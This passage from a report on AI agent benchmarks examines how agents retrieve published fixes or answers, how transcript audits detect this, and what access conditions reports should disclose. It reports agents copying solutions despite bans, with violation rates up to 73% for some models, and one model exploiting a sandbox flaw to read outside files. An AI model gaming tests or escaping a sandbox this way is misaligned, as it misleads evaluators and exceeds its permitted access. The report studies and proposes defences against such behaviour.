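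A tester therefore needs to audit the reruns as well. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes such an audit in a project where agents wrote programs to solve logic problems. The testers had banned internet access and existing solvers. They invalidated seven runs, repeated them, and audited the new runs.

### How reliable is a transcript audit?

If a tester counts retrieved answers as wrong, any mistake in the audit changes the corrected score. Misclassifying 5% of Opus 4.8's successful runs, all in the same direction, would change its corrected score of 32% by more than four points. The 73.0% from the full rerun doesn't depend on the audit.

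Audits differ in what they show the reviewer. Cursor's reviewer was a model that read the task description and the full transcript but did not know whether the run had passed, so it could not treat an unexpected success as a sign of copying. CAISI tells its reviewers the result because they had trouble working it out from the transcript. It also gives them the intended solution, which made them better at spotting shortcuts. A reviewer who has seen the intended solution may recognise a copy more easily, but could also mistake an independent solution for a copy, especially if the fix is only a line or two.

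In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), several models review each transcript and rate their confidence in each finding from 1 to 10. CAISI reports cases with an average rating of at least 5. A separate flag marks cheating that led directly to a successful solution.

The audit in *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding model, similarly distinguishes whether a lookup occurred from whether it could plausibly have changed the result. An agent that writes a working repair and then opens the published fix to compare them has made a lookup, but should not lose credit for the repair.

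Liu and Han used a simpler audit that searched the agents' commands for known ways of fetching a fix, such as opening a pull request's changes on GitHub. Of the 312 DeepSeek and Qwen runs it found, 152 referred to the task's own issue or pull request by number. Anyone can repeat the search and get the same count, but it can miss routes the tester didn't think to include, and it doesn't show whether the agent used what it fetched.

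Jain does not report how often the auditor's decisions matched human judgements. The auditor found retrieved fixes in some failed runs, which is a reason for some caution because an exact copy of the published fix should normally pass. The agents may have copied some fixes incompletely, the tests may have been unreliable, or the auditor may have made mistakes. Audits can also miss many copied solutions. HackDetect did so on the runs that Shao and colleagues labelled by hand, and Anthropic's first detector missed all of the BrowseComp cases behind its March corrections.

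People don't always agree on these cases either. To check their own method, two of Luo and colleagues' authors independently labelled 39 passing runs as legitimate or unearned. They agreed on 34, or 87.2%. But Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.25, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. It is defined as

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Here p_e works out at about 83%, which can happen when most of the labels fall into one category. The 87.2% is therefore less impressive than it looks.

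When the authors divided unearned passes into deliberate violations and other cases, they agreed on 31 of the 39 runs, and kappa rose to 0.54. One author was consistently stricter than the other. The automated judges matched the authors on all 31 runs where the authors agreed, but those were the clear cases. With only 31 runs, the judges' error rate even on clear cases could be as high as about 9%.

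### Violation rates from one model to the next

Luo and colleagues at Scale AI used this method to audit 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks, covering 29 model-benchmark pairs. A program first looks for signs of a violation, such as commands that read the repository's history. One language model then judges the run, a second challenges the verdict, and another settles disagreements. A run counts as a violation only if it shows that the agent knowingly used an improper method and that this affected, or was meant to affect, the grade.

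These are the results for SWE-bench Pro:

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | Rate (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24 | 15–38 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73 | 60–84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11 | 4–25 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2 | 1–7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68 | 59–76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0 | 0–4 |

The rates rise steeply and then fall in the newest models. Across all five benchmarks, most of the fall is in violations that involve reference solutions or hidden tests. The newest models may have stopped looking for fixes, but the testers did not give every group the same access to the network and repository history, so GPT-6 Astra's zero may instead mean that it could not reach the fixes. Luo and colleagues say that they do not attribute the fall to better alignment.

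The number of attempts also differed: Opus 4.7 had three at each task, and the other models in the table had one. A task counts as a violation if any passing attempt contains one, so Opus 4.7 had more chances to have a task counted. With equal attempts, the rise from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 might have been steeper.

The table includes only tasks that the models passed, which creates a selection effect: a task drops out of the comparison if a model fails it because it stopped copying. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had violations on 12 of them. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, the violation rate was 66.7% for Fable 5 and 11.1% for Fable 5.1. Selection therefore explains about 7 points of the 62-point fall.

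The same comparison also suggests that Fable 5 could have solved many of the tasks on which it copied answers without copying. Fable 5 committed violations on 36 of the compared tasks. The newer Fable 5.1 passed 24 of those, at most four of them with a violation, so it solved at least 20 of the 36 without one. Fable 5.1 is a different model, so this doesn't show exactly what Fable 5 could have done.

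### Counting violations as failures can reverse a ranking

Fable 5 passed 52 of the 70 SWE-bench Pro tasks in its sample and Fable 5.1 passed 36 of 70, so Fable 5 leads by 23 percentage points before any correction. If violations count as failures, Fable 5 has 13 successes and Fable 5.1 has 32, so Fable 5.1 leads by 27 points. In Anthropic's tests, the two models were only 1.2 points apart.

The two OpenAI models' scores give a clearer reason to be cautious about counting violations as failures. Doing so leaves GPT-5.6 Sol with 33 of 104 tasks (32%) and GPT-6 Astra with 96 (92%). Dan and colleagues found that under the locked protocol of SWE-Bench Pro V2, where neither model could look up a fix, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.5% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. Even allowing for the repairs to the V2 tasks, a 60-point difference in ability would be hard to reconcile with that 1.4-point difference.

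Applying these violation rates to published scores would also be a mistake. GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol both passed all 104 of their sampled tasks, although GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on SWE-bench Pro is 64.6%. The sample therefore probably favoured tasks that these models had already passed, and their violation rate on the full benchmark could differ.

### Why no single discount fits every model

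In the three cases at the start of this section, the rerun removed between about a quarter and a third of the points that came from retrieved answers. These cases don't support a general rule of deducting 30% of those points from any open-network score. One of them rests on only eleven questions, and the loss can be much larger, as the robot task shows. A stronger model would also tend to lose less, because it can solve more of the tasks itself.

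Even if the 30% rule held for every model, the number of points deducted would depend on how often each model retrieved answers. In Liu and Han's early runs on SWE-bench Verified, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix in 71% of runs and nearly always passed when they did. The rule would take about 20 points off their combined score. The Claude models fetched it in fewer than 1% of runs and would lose at most about 0.3 points.

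Gupta and colleagues found a similar division when they examined only the leaked repository history. Access to that history raised SWE-bench Pro scores by up to 6.9% for the models it affected, but six of the 13 models they audited had no confirmed cases of using it. Deducting the same amount from every model's score would penalise those that had gained nothing.

A correction measured for one model may not apply even to the same model in another harness. Opus 4.8 scored 68.5% on SWE-bench Pro in Gupta and colleagues' harness, with future commits still in the containers. Subtracting the 14.1 points it lost in Cursor's rerun would give 54.4%, far below the 73.0% it scored at Cursor with both routes closed. The model may have looked up fewer fixes in Gupta and colleagues' harness, in which case most of that deduction would be for lookups that never happened.

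The violation rate also varies by benchmark. Luo and colleagues found violations on 68% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks they compared for GPT-5.6 Sol, 13% of those from Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 4% of those from a set of test-writing tasks.

Without a rerun, an audit can give an approximate range for the corrected score. The upper end is the original score, and the lower end is the score with all retrieved answers counted as wrong. The lower end is reliable only if the audit found nearly all the retrieved answers. For the Opus 4.6 team on BrowseComp, the range is 85.9% to 86.8%, which is narrow enough for most comparisons. For Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, it is 32% to 87%, so a useful corrected score requires a rerun.

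## What should a benchmark report state about access?

CAISI was searching its old test logs for cheating when it realised that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access and other evaluators had been running it without. The benchmark's documentation gave no preferred setting, so CAISI learned of the difference from transcripts that the other evaluators had posted. Readers who have only the scores can't detect or correct for such a difference. Writing down the access rule takes very little work compared with rerunning the benchmark, and several organisations have published advice on what evaluators should disclose.

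### What existing guidance asks for

CAISI recommends that the developer of each benchmark document what the agent should be able to use, including whether it should have internet access, and which rules the instructions should contain. If the document is public, other researchers can propose changes when they find a new loophole. CAISI also advises testers to delete any repository history that leaks the solution, but it doesn't ask them to report what they deleted.

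CAISI also asks evaluators to share their transcripts. The SWE-bench project hosts logs of leaderboard submissions, so outsiders could check whether earlier submissions had used the history leak once it was known. Evaluators who can't share everything can share transcripts for a representative sample of tasks, or at least describe their configuration and how they checked for cheating.

Han and colleagues want developers of search agents to disclose their search filters, how they audit transcripts, and the scores after filtering and auditing. They also ask for complete transcripts from open-source agents and summaries from proprietary ones. Their own paper helpfully gives the dates on which they used Perplexity's agents, May 15 to June 15, 2025. The dates matter because they later asked for several public copies of Humanity's Last Exam to be removed, so anyone repeating the experiment would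 be searching a different version of the web.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for designers of agent benchmarks. Under the checklist, designers should state software versions in the prompt, make sure that outside services are available, isolate the agent from the correct answers, and freeze the setup when they release the benchmark. Thirteen further items concern reporting, such as publishing the data and the harness, giving statistical uncertainty, and including scores for people and for trivial agents. None of the items requires designers to report the network rule or the state of the repository history.

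The checklist's treatment of SWE-bench Verified shows why a general question about isolation isn't enough. In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues gave the benchmark the point for isolation because the agent couldn't access the host computer's files or the real fixes. Two months later, Kahn reported that the fixes were in the repository history. Zhu and colleagues also gave GAIA the point for an environment that doesn't change, even though it requires searching the web, which changes. An assessor who had to describe the history and the network separately would have been more likely to notice both problems.

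Freezing the environment is still good advice where possible. OSWorld, a test of computer use, relied on live websites, and changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score on the section by 28 percentage points. A BrowseComp run on the live web can't use a frozen environment, so the next best option is to record when the run took place.

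Government guidance is less specific so far. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a first draft of voluntary guidance for language models and agents, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) reports that the draft treats internet access as a particularly consequential decision because access can introduce contamination. In August, NIST published a draft of a more general method for designing tests of any AI system. Its announcement, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), does not mention network access or search tools.

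In July, government bodies from nine countries and the European Union published their own advice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It does not cover agent evaluations and refers readers elsewhere for how to configure sandboxes, including to the first draft of NIST AI 800-2 and the checklist by Zhu and colleagues. An evaluator who follows those two references finds a draft and a checklist with no item on the network rule.

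The same document usefully distinguishes grading, which should always be the same for every model, from the conditions for producing answers, which evaluators may vary if they want to see the best each model can do. Access is one of those conditions. Two evaluators could both follow this advice, one with the network open and the other with it closed, and readers would need to know which was which.

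### Who follows the advice?

Zhu and colleagues found that eight of the ten benchmarks they assessed had unacknowledged weaknesses in their design or implementation, and that none met every reporting item. These findings date from the checklist's release, so they don't show how many designers have used it since.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) cites the checklist when explaining its choice of benchmarks. This is weak evidence of wider adoption, because Kapoor, Zhu and several others worked on both papers. But the leaderboard follows much of the other advice. It runs agents through a common evaluation system, and its developers have published the logs of all 21,730 runs, which cover nine models and nine benchmarks.

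Sharing and reading the logs proved useful. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to help review logs from four of the benchmarks and found agents looking up the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. They also found leaked test data in one harness and discarded its results. Earlier researchers had run only two of the nine benchmarks in the same harness with four or more of the models, so there was little basis for comparison. The leaderboard sorts results by model, benchmark and harness but not by access, which is a problem only if agents in the same harness have different access.

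Developers fairly often disclose filtering on Humanity's Last Exam. Across Zoom AI's two July tables, 45 of the 69 entries (65%) have the badge for filtering, though a brief mention is enough to get it. Few developers publish their whole blocklist, as Anthropic does.

There is no comparable count for coding benchmarks. ProgramBench and SWE-Bench Pro V2 include network rules, much as CAISI recommends, but the 2025 description of the SWE-bench Bash Only leaderboard had no such rule.

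### A minimal access statement

None of these guidelines covers everything that has been shown to change a score. The eight fields below combine the guidance with results from the experiments on access, and no organisation has issued them as a standard.

| Field | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Every tool the agent has, and how much of a page it can read | GPT-4.1 gained 8.2 points on BrowseComp-Plus when it could open whole documents |
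| Network rule | What the agent can reach, at which stages, and how the tester enforces the limit | Claude Opus 4.8 lost 14.1 points on SWE-bench Pro when Cursor closed the network and history |
| Allowlist or blocklist | The list and its date | The blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam at Anthropic grew from 54 to 73 entries in less than six weeks |
| Repository history and image | How much history remains, and the version of the environment image | Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points on SWE-bench Multilingual without the future commits |
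| Instructions | The prompt, or at least anything in it about searching, history or forbidden sources | One added instruction raised Qwen3.6 27B's estimated share of runs solved with leaked history from 2.6% to 23.1% |
| Search provider and dates | The search service and the dates of the runs | GPT-5.4's BrowseComp score ranged from 40% to 53% with different search services |
| Audit | Who or what read the transcripts, how many retrieved answers they found, and how these affected the score | Opus 4.8's 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro becomes about 32% if retrieved fixes count as failures |
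| Source of other scores | Who tested each rival or older model, and under which access rule | GPT-5.6 Sol's 64.6% on SWE-bench Pro appears beside Claude scores from a different tester |

The network field has to give the access rule for each stage of a run, because the rule can change between stages. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, for example, the network lock applies only while the agent works, so a plain "yes" or "no" for network access would mislead readers.

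The field also has to state how the rule is enforced, because "no use of git history" could describe either Endor Labs's instruction or Epoch AI's deletion. An entry such as "The harness deletes all commits after the bug report" makes the method clear.

Each field needs a way to distinguish "none" from "unknown". An empty blocklist field may mean that the developer blocked nothing or that it didn't report what it blocked. Leaderboards could also ask for the network rule as one of a few fixed values, such as closed, package registries only, open with a blocklist, fully open, or unknown. Software could then sort entries by rule, and readers could consult the full description for details.

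### Filling in the statement for Claude Fable 5.1

The September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 contains one well-documented score and one with very little documentation. This table fills in the eight fields for both from what Anthropic wrote about them:

| Field | Humanity's Last Exam with tools (65.0%) | SWE-bench Pro (81.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Web search, page fetching, code execution, programmatic tool calling | Not stated |
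| Network rule | The fetch tool opens only addresses already in the conversation; the sandbox's own connection is not stated | Not stated |
| Allowlist or blocklist | Full blocklist of 73 entries, without a date | Not stated |
| Repository history and image | Does not apply | Not stated |
| Instructions | Not stated | Not stated |
| Search provider and dates | Not stated | Not stated |
| Audit | Claude Opus 5 read every transcript; confirmed copying counts as wrong; number of cases not stated | Not stated |
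| Source of other scores | No rival's score in this row | Rivals' system cards or leaderboards, without saying which |

For Humanity's Last Exam, the most important missing details are the search provider and the dates of the runs. A change of provider, rather than the longer blocklist, could explain why Claude Opus 5's score fell between the July and September cards. The blocklist's missing date is less serious because the list can't be newer than the card, but readers still can't tell whether all three Claude models in the row were tested with the same version.

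It is also unclear whether programs the model wrote could connect to the internet from the sandbox. Anthropic restricted the fetch tool because it offered a way around the sandbox, which suggests the sandbox's own connection was closed or restricted.

The SWE-bench Pro column is almost empty. Anthropic refers readers to the Opus 5 card for the evaluation details of older Claude models. Readers therefore can't assume that Fable 5.1 and its predecessors worked under the same conditions, even though one company tested them all.

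In the same card, Anthropic gives more detail about its Terminal-Bench 4.0 results. It names its harness, states the number of trials and the standard error, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score comes from the public leaderboard and a run in Codex. It also lists the leaderboard's scores for two Anthropic models. Opus 5 scored 51.8% on the leaderboard and 52.3% in Anthropic's test, while Fable 5 scored 44.5% and 42.0%. Agreement with an outside tester makes the Terminal-Bench scores more credible, but it doesn't show which network rule applied to either set.

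Anthropic warns that its scores on DRACO, a test of research reports, are not directly comparable with those in the original paper because it used a different grader model. A similar sentence about network access would help readers of the SWE-bench Pro row.

A complete entry for SWE-bench Pro need not be long. This one is invented:

> The agent has a command line and a file editor but no web tools. While it works, a firewall allows connections only to the model, but the network is open during setup and grading. The repository history is a single commit, in images from August 2026. The prompt is available with the results and does not mention searching. All Claude runs took place from August 10 to 20. A model read every transcript and found no retrieved fixes. The GPT-5.6 Sol score is OpenAI's own, and its network rule is unknown.

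The entry has no separate blocklist or search provider because the agent has no access to the web. As the last sentence shows, a developer can complete the statement without knowing everything about a rival's test, as long as it tells readers what it doesn't know.

### What leaderboards can do

Leaderboards can list scores from different access conditions separately, as Zoom AI does with full-set and text-only scores. Zoom AI also excludes scores on unofficial subsets because they aren't comparable. A coding leaderboard could have one table for runs with a closed network and another for runs with an open one.

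A leaderboard could also require the access fields and show the scores of entries that lack them in a separate, unranked list. If Zoom did this for entries without a filtering badge, the first eight places in its full-set table would stay the same, but its text-only table would lose 14 of its 30 entries, including those now in third, fourth, sixth and tenth place.

Zoom's own system ranks second in that text-only table and has a badge, so the rule would keep it and remove the two entries just below it. That is a reason to have someone other than a competitor decide what counts as adequate disclosure, though it doesn't make the rule wrong. Leaving an entry unranked shouldn't imply that its developer cheated.

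Coding benchmark reports are most informative when they give both an open score and a closed score for the same system. A reader who saw both 87.1% and 73.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 could choose the figure that matched the intended use. Requiring both scores would also prevent a developer from running the test both ways and publishing only the higher result.

The second score can come from a random sample of the benchmark's tasks. Suppose that blocking internet access changed the result on about a quarter of the tasks, mostly from pass to fail, and lowered the score by 14 points. A rerun on 200 randomly chosen tasks would then measure the gap with a standard error of a little over three points. That is precise enough to detect a 14-point gap, but a sample of this size could easily miss a gap of three points.

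Many developers already publish two scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Developers could add a third, with code execution but no web access. On BrowseComp, a closed-book score would help readers spot models, such as MiniMax M2.5, that can answer many of the questions from memory.

A leaderboard needn't rely on developers' statements if it runs all the models itself, as Kapoor and colleagues do. According to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026), NIST has started a programme that also isolates the test environment and uses data that the developers haven't seen. Participation is voluntary, and the first tests involve image analysis, so the programme doesn't yet offer an alternative to SWE-bench.

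### Costs and weak points

Most of the access statement should take minutes to write, because it describes settings that the tester had to choose to run the benchmark. It would add little to the hundreds of pages that developers already publish about each model. Auditing every transcript takes more work, and a developer that hasn't done it can write "none" in that part of the statement.

Paired scores cost more. The 21,730 runs by Kapoor and colleagues cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each, but they used models from 2025. Anthropic quotes figures from Cursor in which GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort cost $5.69 per task on CursorBench. At that price, a rerun of 200 tasks would cost about $1,100, and one pass through the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro about $4,200. These estimates are rough because the tasks differ. A large developer could easily afford these amounts, but a university group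 testing twenty models might not be able to.

Publishing a blocklist has a different drawback, which is that it tells people where to find the leaked answers. Anthropic's list includes addresses of individual documents and posts as well as whole websites. Anthropic's agents can't open those pages during the test, but another developer's agent might find the system card and use the list to locate them. Anthropic's website isn't on the September blocklist.

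Keeping the list secret would also prevent outsiders from checking it. Anthropic published its lists, so outsiders can look for missing entries and for entries that block too much. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the names of whole sites and share the exact page addresses with other evaluators on request. For a similar reason, CAISI suggests sharing benchmark solutions on request, because they could otherwise end up in training data or in an agent's search results.

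Publishing transcripts carries the same risk. Han and colleagues published their complete logs, but they warn that shared search logs can spread a benchmark's questions beyond their original source. Releasing a transcript from Humanity's Last Exam could put another copy of the question online, perhaps with its answer. Restricting downloads would help only partly, as the open copies of the exam on Hugging Face show. If a benchmark depends on keeping its answers offline, publishing a sample of transcripts or a summary of the audit is safer than publishing every transcript.

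Some testers can't supply all this information because the agent is a finished product with its own search tool. Han and colleagues could run their full set of filter experiments only on Perplexity's agents, because the public interfaces of the Claude, Gemini and OpenAI search tools offered too few filters. In such cases, the tester can report the product's name, the date and the visible settings, and mark the rest as unknown. A leaderboard should list these products separately from agents whose access the tester controlled.

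The date is also useful because some providers replace the model behind a service without announcing it, as Kapoor and colleagues found. If a product's score changes between March and June, the company may have changed the model, the search tool or both.

Developers also have a commercial reason not to disclose network access. If two companies test with the network open and both score 85%, but only one discloses the access, readers will discount that company's score and may accept the other's at face value. Voluntary guidance does little to prevent this, because a company that ignores it gains an advantage. Leaderboards can remove some of that advantage by not ranking scores with undisclosed access conditions, and customers can do the same by asking for the access statement before buying.

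Even a complete statement can be wrong if the tester didn't enforce the rule. CAISI advises evaluators to put in the prompt all the rules they intend to enforce and no others, then check the transcripts for violations. In the *AuraForge* runs, some agents retrieved the original solution even though the instructions banned it. A report on such a test should describe the network as open, regardless of the prompt's instructions.

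Technical limits can fail too. An Anthropic partner testing Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards) saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and did not report any effect on a benchmark score. But a tester unaware of the flaw could in good faith have described the sandbox as isolated. Testers should therefore audit transcripts even when the network is closed, and report successful escapes along with retrieved answers.
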